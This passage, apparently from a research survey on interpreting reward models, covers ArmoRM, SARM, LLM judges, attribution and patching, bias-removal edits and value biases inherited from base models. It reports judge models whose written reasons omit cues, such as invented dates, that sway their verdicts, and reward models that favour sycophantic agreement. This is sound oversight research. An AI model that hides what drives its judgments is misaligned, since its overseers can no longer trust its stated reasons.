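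### Nineteen labelled scores

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM from an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion weights. They froze that network and replaced its single output with 19, each trained to predict one kind of rating. The ratings came from eight datasets and covered qualities such as correctness, honesty and code readability. Ratings contain information that preference pairs lose. Two answers rated 1 and 5 make the same pair as two rated 2 and 3, although the first gap is four times as large.

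A second, much smaller network reads the prompt and sets how much each score counts. The final score is

$$R = \sum_{i} g_i \,(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}})$$

where r_i is one of the 19 scores and g_i is its weight for this prompt. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The subtraction is there because most of the scores tended to rise with verbosity. The researchers chose each λ_i so that the corrected score no longer correlated with the verbosity score on a reference dataset. They then trained the weighting network on ordinary preference pairs.

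Leaving verbosity aside, suppose a refusal scores 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, while a full answer scores 0.8 and 0.2. If the prompt asks how to make a weapon, the weights might be 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, which gives the refusal a total of 0.78 and the full answer 0.32. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which would suit a maths question better, would give the refusal 0.36 and the full answer 0.74.

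ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from and 89.3 for one with 340 billion weights. So named parts need not reduce accuracy, though some of the gain may come from the extra training data.

The names of ArmoRM's scores don't fully describe what they predict. The honesty score predicts how GPT-4 graded honesty under a particular rubric, while the correctness score predicts ratings from 200 people in the United States. There are two scores for helpfulness because different raters used different rubrics. Some of the 19 scores are overall grades.

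The weights can also be puzzling. The model's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, includes an example in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and the largest weight, about 0.20, goes to code complexity. This could affect which answer scores higher, because Nadaf found that the final scores of two answers differ by only 0.02 to 0.10 on average, depending on the kind of pair. If two lists of synonyms differed by 0.25 in their code-complexity scores, that alone would change the gap between their final scores by 0.05. The breakdown shows exactly how the model computed the score, but doesn't explain why code complexity should matter to a question about vocabulary.

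Researchers already train models on individual ArmoRM scores. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a language model with 1 billion weights on equal mixtures of two scores, drawn from a set that included honesty, verbosity and safety. If a score's label is wrong, a model trained on that score learns something other than what its developers intended.

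### Testing the labels

In 2026, a researcher audited each of ArmoRM's 19 scores by counting how often it was higher for the answer that people had preferred. Only one score passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of people's choices between chatbot replies. On RewardBench, 17 passed, and 18 passed on HelpSteer2, a collection of answers that people had rated for five qualities.

The pass mark explains part of this difference. A score had to be right on at least 65% of pairs, which is much harder than beating chance. Guessing on 800 pairs would almost never be right more than 55% of the time, and at least three of the failed scores were right 57% to 61% of the time. HH-RLHF is also difficult for any scorer. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on it, and none reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect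 separation of good answers from bad gets 1.

Several scores did worse than chance, possibly because of how the pairs were selected. In one part of HH-RLHF, people chose the more helpful reply, and in another the less harmful one. The researcher took the first 800 pairs rather than a random sample, so one kind may dominate. Where people preferred a refusal, an accurate helpfulness score would often favour the other reply, which would count as a mistake in the audit.

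The good results on the other two datasets don't confirm the labels either. If one answer in a pair is better overall, any score that tracks general quality will pass, whatever its name. Five of ArmoRM's scores come from ratings of code, and at least four of these must have been among the 18 that passed on HelpSteer2, which is not a coding test.

A better test of a name uses pairs of answers that differ mainly in the named quality. The researcher built such pairs from HelpSteer2, with a large difference in one rating and at most a small one in the other four. The table shows how often each score was higher for the right answer.

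| Score | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, overall preference | HelpSteer2, pairs that isolate the quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43% | 65% | 67% |
| Correctness | 45% | 64% | 65% |
| Coherence | 47% | 64% | 67% |
| Complexity | 38% | 61% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 58% | 95% |

The verbosity score clearly responds to verbosity, and the complexity score probably responds to complexity, though only 35 pairs tested it. The correctness score hardly improved when correctness was the main difference. On the pairs that isolated helpfulness, four other scores picked the more helpful answer slightly more often than the helpfulness score did. The test also favoured ArmoRM, because it had learned all five qualities from HelpSteer2's predecessor.

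The audit has a serious flaw of its own, because the researcher must have mislabelled some of the scores. The audit's names include engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which is on ArmoRM's official list. Its findings about safety, for example, may therefore concern a different score. The counts of 1, 17 and 18 don't depend on the names, and the five qualities in the table appear on both lists.

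Across 1,600 answers, the scores for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so raising the weight on one would have nearly the same effect as raising the weight on the other. Some correlation is reasonable, since wrong answers are rarely helpful. But the 19 scores also share a frozen network that had already learned to produce a single overall preference, which may have left little information for telling the qualities apart. The audit partly supports this explanation. It found that the scores' reward directions were nearly independent, which suggests that most of the overlap comes from the internal numbers they all use.

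### A score made of features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (AAAI 2026) describes SARM, a reward model that needs no ratings of separate qualities. Its named parts are the features of a sparse autoencoder.

The researchers first trained the autoencoder on the internal numbers halfway through Llama 3, using only the last token of each sentence. They expected numbers from that position to reflect the meaning of the whole sentence rather than of one word. They then discarded the upper half of the network and gave each feature a single weight. Finally, they trained these weights and the remaining layers on about 80,000 preference pairs, while keeping the autoencoder fixed. The score is

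$$r = \sum_{i} z_i \, w_i$$

where z_i is the activity of feature i and w_i is its weight. For the version built from the 8-billion-weight Llama, the dictionary has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 can be active on any answer. Unlike Nadaf's proposed breakdown of an ordinary reward model, this one is exact, because only the features contribute to the score.

GPT-4o named the features from texts that activated them. "Calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations" have positive weights, while "harmful actions and advice" has a negative one. The names are approximate. A routine offer to answer further questions was one of the texts that activated "ethical considerations", and advice about using aliases to avoid attention activated "derogatory and offensive". Reward training also changed the layers that feed the autoencoder, so a feature that had one clear meaning in the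 original language model may have acquired others.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, even though it had only 4.3 billion weights after its network was cut in half. An older Skywork model with 8 billion weights scored 71.8, and ArmoRM scored 66.5. The comparison left out Skywork-V2-8B, which once led that ranking. Two smaller SARMs built from a 3-billion-weight Llama scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4, so the features contributed to accuracy.

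To show that a developer could adjust the model's preferences, the researchers picked the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and barely moved for everything else. Part of this follows from the formula, because multiplying w_i by k changes a score by (k − 1) z_i w_i, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. The experiment therefore shows that the feature is active mainly on good answers to safety prompts. The researchers adjusted only one feature and did not report whether the change made the model choose the right answer more often.

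### Judges that give reasons

For a judge model, the named parts can be criteria written as full sentences. A rubric might give three points for naming the right sport and one for answering briefly, and a developer can change either criterion by rewriting it. Many judges also explain their verdicts, which seems to show even more directly what they reward.

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges that grade speech, distinguishes two ways such an explanation can fail. The verdict may not follow from the stated reasons, or the reasons may not reflect the evidence that affected the verdict. Earlier work on speech judges found that their verdicts usually matched their stated reasons. This is only mildly reassuring, because a judge could reach a verdict on other grounds and then write reasons to fit it.

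Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this by attaching invented labels to pairs of answers, for example dating one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. They then swapped the labels and left the answers unchanged. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the more recent date. On creative writing, the difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons.

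Two of the six judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, mentioned the dates in about half of their reasons on factual questions, but the labels still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, they almost never mentioned the dates, though the shifts were still around 30 points. Labels about who had written an answer had smaller effects, and the judges hardly ever mentioned those either.

A date can be relevant to a factual question, so some of the shift may have been sensible. Leaving the date out of the stated reasons is still a problem for anyone who relies on them. However, the judges were older models, and the researchers asked them for a choice and a concise reason, so they had little room to mention every factor.

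Reasons written before the verdict seem to influence it. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges became less consistent when told to give their verdicts without explaining them first. But written reasoning can also omit what matters. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models often followed a hint without saying so.

Newer models are still open to irrelevant influences. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, gave nine models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a statement that most people had chosen option B, that experts recommended it, or that the user thought it was right. Accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 97%, depending on the model and the cue, and no model reached 91% on all four kinds of cue. The models would have made some of these mistakes without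 a cue. On preference pairs in which the user stated an opinion, no model averaged above 60%.

The researchers then had a second model read the first one's reasoning and give the final answer. When the user had stated an opinion, Qwen2.5-72B alone was right 65.5% of the time, and GLM-5 was right 89% of the time after reading Qwen's reasoning. But GLM-5 had scored 88.5% without that reasoning, so reading it added almost nothing. When the cue was a false majority, Kimi K2.5's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 40% after it read Qwen's reasoning. Readable reasons may therefore persuade a reader to accept a wrong verdict instead of helping them see that it is wrong.

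### The knowledge behind a criterion

Some named parts have a clear meaning. Length is one, because a simple program can count the words in a reply, whereas no simple program can measure accuracy on every subject. Oprea and Bâra added four signals to their text models: the reply's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely its meaning matched the prompt. This raised ROC-AUC to as much as 0.84.

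If a rubric includes accuracy, the judge model has to decide what is accurate from the information it has stored. Its written reasons may show which fact it used, but not how it retrieved that fact. If it retrieved the wrong sport for a little-known athlete, the grade would be wrong even though the reasons quoted the answer correctly and supported the grade. Giving accuracy more points would only increase the mistake's effect on the grade.

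Readable features also don't supply facts that the network lacks. SARM had the best overall score in its comparison but scored only 68.5 on factuality, compared with 82.9 for GPT-4.1 used as a judge and 80.8 for an ordinary reward model with 70 billion weights. The two smallest SARMs scored below 60.

Supporters of named parts can reply that readable criteria still narrow what people need to check. With a single score, a developer can't tell whether an answer lost points for a false claim or for its tone. If four of a rubric's five criteria concern things anyone can see in the answer, such as its format, only the fifth depends on stored knowledge. The developer can test that criterion on answers already known to be true or false. A judge's written reasons also help, since a person can look up any fact they mention.

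For some prompts, the developer can put the fact in the rubric so that the judge doesn't have to recall it. Given the criterion "the answer should name basketball", the judge only has to compare two pieces of text. StepFun's judge similarly compares each answer with a fixed reference. However, someone has to supply the facts, which is manageable for a list of athletes but not for every question users might ask.

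The reply also assumes that a judge grades each criterion separately. ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness and correctness were almost interchangeable, and a judge's accuracy grade could likewise reflect its general impression of an answer. A developer could check this by rewriting answers in a warmer or more confident tone without changing the facts, and seeing whether the accuracy grade changes.

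## Whether internal readings show what causes the score

The components that stand out when researchers examine a reward model's internals may not be the ones its score depends on. This mismatch can occur even in a network with only three components.

Suppose an early component, E, detects something in an answer and passes a signal to two later components, A and B. E adds nothing to the score directly. A and B each add 1 point, so the score is 2. But B adds 2 points if a researcher removes A.

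Attribution counts what each component writes directly to the score, which is 1 for A and 0 for E. But removing A leaves the score at 2, while removing E lowers it to 0. Both measurements are correct. Attribution measures where the points came from when the network ran normally. Only removal tests for a cause, because it measures how the score would have differed without the component.

Attribution probably misses the step where a model looks up a stored fact. In Pythia, a probe could usually find an athlete's sport at the last token of the athlete's name after only six layers. Attribution adds up only what components write at the last token of the answer. A lookup at the name could therefore determine whether "basketball" scores higher than "baseball" and still have an attribution of zero.

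### Compensation in text generators

Real networks also compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a text generator with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the model's top answer, then replaced that layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

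For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the layer's contribution, even though removing a layer can also disrupt later ones, which would add to the fall. When the researchers knocked out an attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. Some late MLPs that normally lowered the top answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. Like E, the earliest layers contributed almost nothing directly, but replacing them had large effects.

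*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures compensation as the difference between a component's direct contribution to the output and the drop in output when it is removed. If an attention head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3.

It is odd that a network should have backups for a failure that never happens in normal use. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent backups are at work all the time. In the toy network, this would mean that B always subtracts A's output from the signal it gets from E:

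$$A = E, \qquad B = 2E - A, \qquad \text{score} = A + B = 2E$$

When E is 1, A and B each write 1. If A is removed, B has nothing to subtract and writes 2. The score stays the same because A cancels out of it.

Weakening A instead of removing it can separate the two explanations. If B subtracts, it should write 1.5 when A writes 0.5, whereas a backup would stay at 1 until A's signal fell far enough to switch it on. Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four text generators that judged paired statements true or false. The statements in each pair differed only in the fact they asserted. In every model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict, and the researchers weakened or reversed those neurons' signal in steps.

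They measured 81 later components, mostly chosen because their weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Of these, 68 responded reliably: 52 pushed against the signal and 16 passed it on. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. This fits subtraction that grows steadily with the signal much better than subtraction that switches on or off.

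Removing a component can therefore mislead too. Someone who removed only A would conclude that it does nothing, although it contributes half the score and B responds to it. Researchers who use different removal methods can also disagree about the same neuron, because replacing its output with zeros, with its average or with its output on another text changes the signal by different amounts.

### Attribution against patching in reward models

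Nadaf compared attribution with patching in the Skywork and ArmoRM reward models, which each have 64 attention and MLP components. Nadaf calculated every component's attribution, then patched the components one at a time, replacing each one's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected one. If the components with the largest attributions also had the largest patching effects, the rank correlation between the two would be close to 1.

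It averaged −0.26 on Skywork and −0.03 on ArmoRM. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, but the largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.3 points), the second MLP (11.5) and the first attention layer (6.1). For Skywork's correctness pair, attention layers between 9 and 14 had the largest patching effects.

Each average comes from three preference pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The six correlations ranged from −0.45 to +0.13. A single pair could refute the claim that attribution always finds the components that matter, but three are too few to show how often it fails or whether the relationship is usually negative. Three of the six correlations were statistically significant, but those tests treat the 64 components as the sample, so they don't show whether the results hold for other pairs. Patching took about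 half an hour per pair on Skywork. Twenty pairs for each quality would have taken about 30 hours, so a much better estimate is feasible.

The patching effects are also suspect. If every component's output came from the rejected answer, the model would give the rejected answer's score. On Skywork's helpfulness pairs, the two answers' scores differ by 6.4 points on average. A change of 30 points from swapping one component's output suggests that the swap put the network into a state that neither answer would produce.

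This is probably because the library copies outputs position by position, although the two answers use different words. The fiftieth token might be "the" in one answer and "energy" in the other. Swapping the first MLP's outputs therefore partly scrambles the text for every later layer. The first MLP could rank highest because of this scrambling, regardless of its role in judging helpfulness.

The bottom of the ranking is also doubtful. Nadaf reports that patching late MLPs had almost no effect on the score and suggests that parallel paths compensated. But only the rescaling and the scoring layer come after the last MLP, so no later component can compensate for a change in its output. Swapping that output at the last token should have changed the score noticeably.

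The library's documentation points to another explanation. When two answers differ in length, the swap covers only the positions they share. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its original outputs, so swapping the last MLP cannot affect the score. In such pairs, the procedure would make late MLPs look unimportant even if the score depended heavily on them.

Pairs that match token for token except in one place would avoid both problems. The two answers about LeBron James would work if "basketball" and "baseball" have the same number of tokens. The toy network and the work on text generators give good reason to expect attribution and patching to disagree in reward models, but Nadaf's figures are weak evidence of how much they disagree.

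### Adding a concept

Nadaf also tested whether six concepts affect the score. Nadaf found each concept's direction as Fein and colleagues did for hedging, by taking the average difference between answers with and without that concept. The alignment in the table is how closely that direction matches the reward direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Nadaf then added each direction to the residual stream at several strengths. The slope is the change in Skywork's score for each unit added.

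| Concept | Alignment | Slope | Slope divided by alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The score rose in almost perfectly straight lines, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents agreement, for example, as a direction. But the last column is nearly constant, and arithmetic alone would produce that if the direction went in just before the scoring layer. Adding α units of a direction v, which has length 1, changes the score by

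$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) - w \cdot h = \alpha\,(w \cdot v) = \alpha\,\lVert w \rVert \times \text{alignment}$$

Here ‖w‖, the length of the reward direction, is the same for every concept. Any direction, even a random one, would give a straight line. The rescaling before the scoring layer changes the constant by nearly the same factor for each concept.

The library adds directions at the final layer by default, and the ratios are consistent with that setting. The slopes are therefore a second measurement of alignment and add almost no evidence about causes. On ArmoRM the ratio varies by a factor of about two, as expected, because Nadaf again used the average of the model's 19 reward directions.

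The directions' labels are also doubtful. The confidence and hedging directions both raise Skywork's score, even though confidence and hedging are close to opposites. The verbosity direction raises the score too, but when Nadaf used Skywork to score pairs of answers that differed in confidence or length, the hedged and shorter versions scored higher. Each comparison used only two or three pairs, so the results are inconclusive.

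A more informative experiment would add each direction at an earlier layer, so that the rest of the network had to process it, and compare the effect with that of adding random directions. The results might still vary, since the effects of adding a direction depend heavily on the layer and the strength (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026).

### Removing a bias

The study by Fein and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also edits the final layer. To remove a direction p of length 1, they subtract the part of the stream that lies along it:

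$$w \cdot \big(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h$$

The right-hand side shows that this is the same as changing the reward direction so that it ignores p. The formula gives the effect on any one score but not on the model's choices, because p might miss the bias or carry information that the model needs. Fein and colleagues tested this on new answers, so their experiment could have failed in a way that the concept experiment could not. It still tests only the last step, so it cannot show which earlier components detect hedging.

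The experiments covered the three Skywork models, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one from OpenAssistant. The edit worked best on hedging. Before the edit, the models' accuracy was 9 to 31 percentage points lower when the correct answer was hedged. Afterwards, the difference was at most 4 points in either direction.

The edit also showed that a blanket penalty for hedging had been masking a preference that depended on whether the model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, the Skywork model built on Llama had scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one about 99% of the time, whether or not it got the question right. After the edit, it scored the direct version higher on 65% of the questions it got right and 34% of those it got wrong.

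The results for length were more mixed. The newer models penalised long answers, probably because their developers had trained them to avoid the opposite bias. The Allen Institute's model preferred a correct solution to a wrong one on 81% of school maths problems when the correct solution was concise, but on only 56% when it was wordy. The edit raised the figure for wordy solutions to 76%. For the Llama-based Skywork model, that figure rose only from 68% to 70%. Biases towards options in particular positions fell significantly in some models and hardly changed in others.

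The edit did not fix sycophancy. The researchers took questions that a reward model could answer and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models then preferred the reply that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement from the Allen Institute's model lowered this on MMLU from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also lowered how often the model accepted a correct suggestion, from 83% to 37%. The direction represents agreement whether or not the user is right, so removing it discourages agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

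Fein and colleagues also class a preference for particular language models' writing styles as resistant, but their evidence is mixed. They trained classifiers to recognise each bias in the reward models' internal numbers, then removed one direction and trained the classifiers again. For style, the second classifier did little better than guessing in four of the five models, much as it did for position.

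The edits had little effect on mean accuracy on RewardBench 2. It was 70.1% before the edits, the same after removing the hedging direction, and 69.3% after removing the direction for length or position. The statistical test was designed only to rule out a loss of five points or more, which is a generous margin.

The Allen Institute's model also lost 1.9 points after the length edit, which the average obscures. When the researchers had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to open-ended prompts, a newly fitted length edit improved the other four models' choices but worsened this model's. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by an overlapping team, classifies that result as a failed correction. Yet among the newer models, this was the one whose length bias the edit had reduced most on maths problems.

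### Using readings to propose causes

Nadaf recommends using attribution to explore and then checking important claims with patching, rather than ignoring internal readings because they can mislead. The work on biases supports this approach. Average differences in the internal numbers suggested directions for both hedging and agreement, and removing them showed that only the hedging direction could be taken out without losing something valuable.

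But using a reading to choose which components to test saves time only if it ranks real causes near the top more often than chance would. Attribution will often fail to do this for early components such as E. If the correlations Nadaf found were typical, patching components at random would find the important ones at least as quickly.

The gradient is a better guide because it accounts for every path from a component to the score. In the toy network, it is 2 for E and 0 for A, which is exactly how much the score drops when each is removed. In a real network, it only approximates the effect of removal, because components do not always respond linearly. Riggs used this approximation to shortlist features before removing them one at a time.

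*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a model that plays chess, notes that the conclusion of such a check can depend on what researchers replace, what they replace it with and what they measure. It therefore applies six interventions of increasing severity. Rewriting the answer, as He and colleagues do, is also an intervention. It only puts the network into states that text can produce, but it cannot show which component is responsible for the score.

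Hedging is the best-supported case because rewriting the answers and editing the internal numbers point to the same cause. An equivalent test for the fact about LeBron James would be to find where the network looks up his sport, disrupt that lookup, and see whether the reward model stops preferring "basketball" while still judging other athletes correctly.

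## How much of the score comes from the underlying language model

A reward model can get a preference from its preference pairs or from its base model, the language model it was built from. The source matters to an auditor because developers can read the pairs and count what people chose. A commenter explained one reward model's low scores for web addresses this way. If the pairs determined everything a reward model rewards, an auditor could learn much about it by inspecting them.

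Even a million preference pairs cover only a tiny fraction of the answers a chatbot could write. To score the rest, the reward model has to generalise, and it may rely on associations that the base model formed during pretraining, when it learned to predict text. Nobody chose those associations as a standard for good answers, and people could not find them by reading the pairs.

### Scoring every one-word answer

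A 2025 study by Christian and colleagues gave an early sign that the base model matters. They used ten reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions asking for the greatest, best and worst thing ever. Four of the models were built on Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3.

Two of the reward models came from the same developer, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. For the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, with "felicity", "wonder" and "hope" also scoring high. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" slightly above "LOVE" and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The models differed even more in their lowest scores, which the Gemma-based model gave mostly to slurs and words for violence and the Llama-based model gave mostly to fragments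 of computer code.

The researchers compared such rankings with people's using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Its visitors had made about 1.8 million choices covering some 7,500 people, objects and ideas. Two reward models would put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the website's visitors would agree about 65% of the time. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five of the ten models, "Sports bra" for another, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM.

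The models also gave very low scores to some groups of people. The website's visitors, who are not a representative sample of people, ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models' average rank was 6,591st. In the one-word test, the Llama-based model described above gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score. A search through slightly longer answers found "Jews" among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question, which suggests that the model penalised any mention of the group. The researchers suspect that the low scores come from the preference data, because names of groups often appear in the offensive answers that people reject. They could not check this, since developers document their training data poorly.

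The scores distinguished more finely between good answers than between bad ones. On the "greatest" question, they varied more among positive words than negative words, while on the "worst" question they tended to vary more among negative words. The models also agreed with people more about the 100 items people ranked highest than about the 100 they ranked lowest. Most models ranked "The Holocaust", which people ranked last, considerably higher. The researchers suggest that asking raters only which answer is better may leave a reward model less sensitive to how bad a bad answer is.

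Because the list is complete, the top token is the highest-scoring one-token answer to that question. But a chatbot in training rarely gives one-word answers, and there are too many longer ones to list. For these, Christian and colleagues used a search that starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by the gradient of the score. This search can find high-scoring answers but doesn't guarantee that they are the best. For the Gemma-based model, it found a three-token answer, "LIFE" with some punctuation, that scored 9.4, compared with about 4.6 for the best single token.

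The study gave only weak evidence about the base model's influence. On its own, the base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how closely the models' rankings agreed. Most of that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for the models' places on the RewardBench leaderboard. Three of the four Gemma-based models were at the top of that leaderboard, so the base model's influence was hard to separate from that of leaderboard position.

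### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested the contrast between "love" and "freedom" more systematically. Psychologists distinguish agency (a person's own goals) from communion (relationships with others). A dictionary compiled by experts lists words for each, such as "success" and "skills" for agency and "friends" and "love" for communion. The researchers had ten reward models score these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

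On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. A general tendency to score certain words highly would not explain this, because a model that scored "success" highly whatever the question would rank it highly on both kinds. The same test on moral vocabulary gave weaker evidence, because words about authority, loyalty and sanctity showed the same differences on both kinds of question, which such a tendency could explain.

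The differences for agency and communion were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups of models overlapped considerably. The differences were also relative, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

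### From word probabilities to an implicit reward

If reward models inherit this difference from the language models they are built on, those language models should show it too. The researchers measured how likely small versions of Gemma and Llama were to answer the same questions with each of 82 nouns from the dictionary. Llama again favoured nouns about agency and Gemma nouns about communion, and these preferences again reversed on negative questions. This was true of both the instruction-trained and the purely pretrained versions. The pretrained result matters because instruction training often includes preference data, which could have introduced the difference.

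The researchers then compared the two generators across their whole shared vocabulary, using a result from the mathematics of RLHF. RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. If the starting model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π₁, and the reward is r, then ideal training produces a model with probabilities

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

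Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z_x makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z_x$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The formula also works when neither model was trained from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives an implicit reward, which is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

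Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 2% of the time and Llama does so 40% of the time. The ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is 3.0. If the figures for "Love" are 60% and 15%, the logarithm of the ratio is −1.4. But a scrap of code with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a hundred million in Llama gets 9.2 and ranks first, although both models would almost never write it. The researchers therefore multiplied each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.63 for "Freedom", −0.52 for "Love" and almost zero for the code.

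To check this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and compared it with the original. All ten words ranked at the top. When they then compared a small Llama with a small Gemma, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, usually by more when the models were larger. However, all 21 results concern one question, and the pairings reuse the same few models.

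### How much preference data it takes

Developers use different data and methods, so comparing published reward models cannot isolate the effect of the base model. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models instead, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They trained one model from each base on the same preference data with the same settings. The data were about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork and sets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection.

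With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training, narrowed during roughly the first third, and then stopped narrowing. By then, the Gemma-based model had raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based one for communion words such as "families". The preference data therefore reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen 2.5, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with Llama remained at the largest amount of data. With the Skywork pairs, that gap seemed to widen.

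A clear gap also remained between two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its associations too. In their own training, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. This could also have preserved the base model's associations, and training all the weights might have removed more of the gap with the same data.

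### Other explanations

The experiments rule out several other explanations for the difference between Llama and Gemma. The preference data and developers' methods can't be the only causes, because the difference appeared even when both were identical. It doesn't depend on one phrasing of the question, and it also appeared when the researchers included verbs and adjectives. It isn't limited to small models, since the published reward models had up to 27 billion weights.

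It is less clear that the reward models inherited values. A Llama-based scorer might give "freedom" a high score because Llama assigns that word a high probability after that question. The earlier study found signs of this effect. Even after allowing for how positive or negative words were, five of the ten models scored common words higher on the "greatest" question, and eight did on the "worst" question. One-word answers can't distinguish a scorer that values freedom from one that favours the word because it is probable. Longer answers would help, because a scorer that valued freedom should favour advice to leave a stifling job even if the word never appears. Nobody has yet compared Llama-based and Gemma-based models in this way.

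Some evidence suggests that reward models give higher scores to full-length answers that resemble what their base model would write. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models rank answers that eight language models had written to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same pattern held for the other base models. The effect was slight, but it remained when the researchers compared only reward models trained on the same data.

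Text generators also keep some of their original leanings through preference training. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), researchers asked models what a person would say to a friend whose cake deserved, for example, one star out of five, and used the replies to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did, across two preference datasets and two training methods. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two models did not converge.

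These results support the conclusion that general associations from pretraining can carry over into the score, but they don't show that a reward model inherits a whole system of values. Preference training clearly changes a good deal. "Pizza", "Chocolate" and "God" were among the most likely answers from some pretrained Gemma models to the question about the greatest thing ever, but none of them ranked near the top for the reward models. Elle's *Reward Model Perspectives* compared reward models' opinions on controversial topics with people's, and found a poor match with several demographic groups. Such a mismatch could come from the preference data as easily as from pretraining.

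### Skills and facts

Abilities may also carry over from the base model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on two collections of preference pairs, one from the Allen Institute's Tulu project and one from Skywork. They tested how often each reward model picked the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives the percentage for three base models of similar size. Tulu 3 is derived from Llama 3.1.

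| Test | Preference data | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Tulu 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Tulu | 64.5 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
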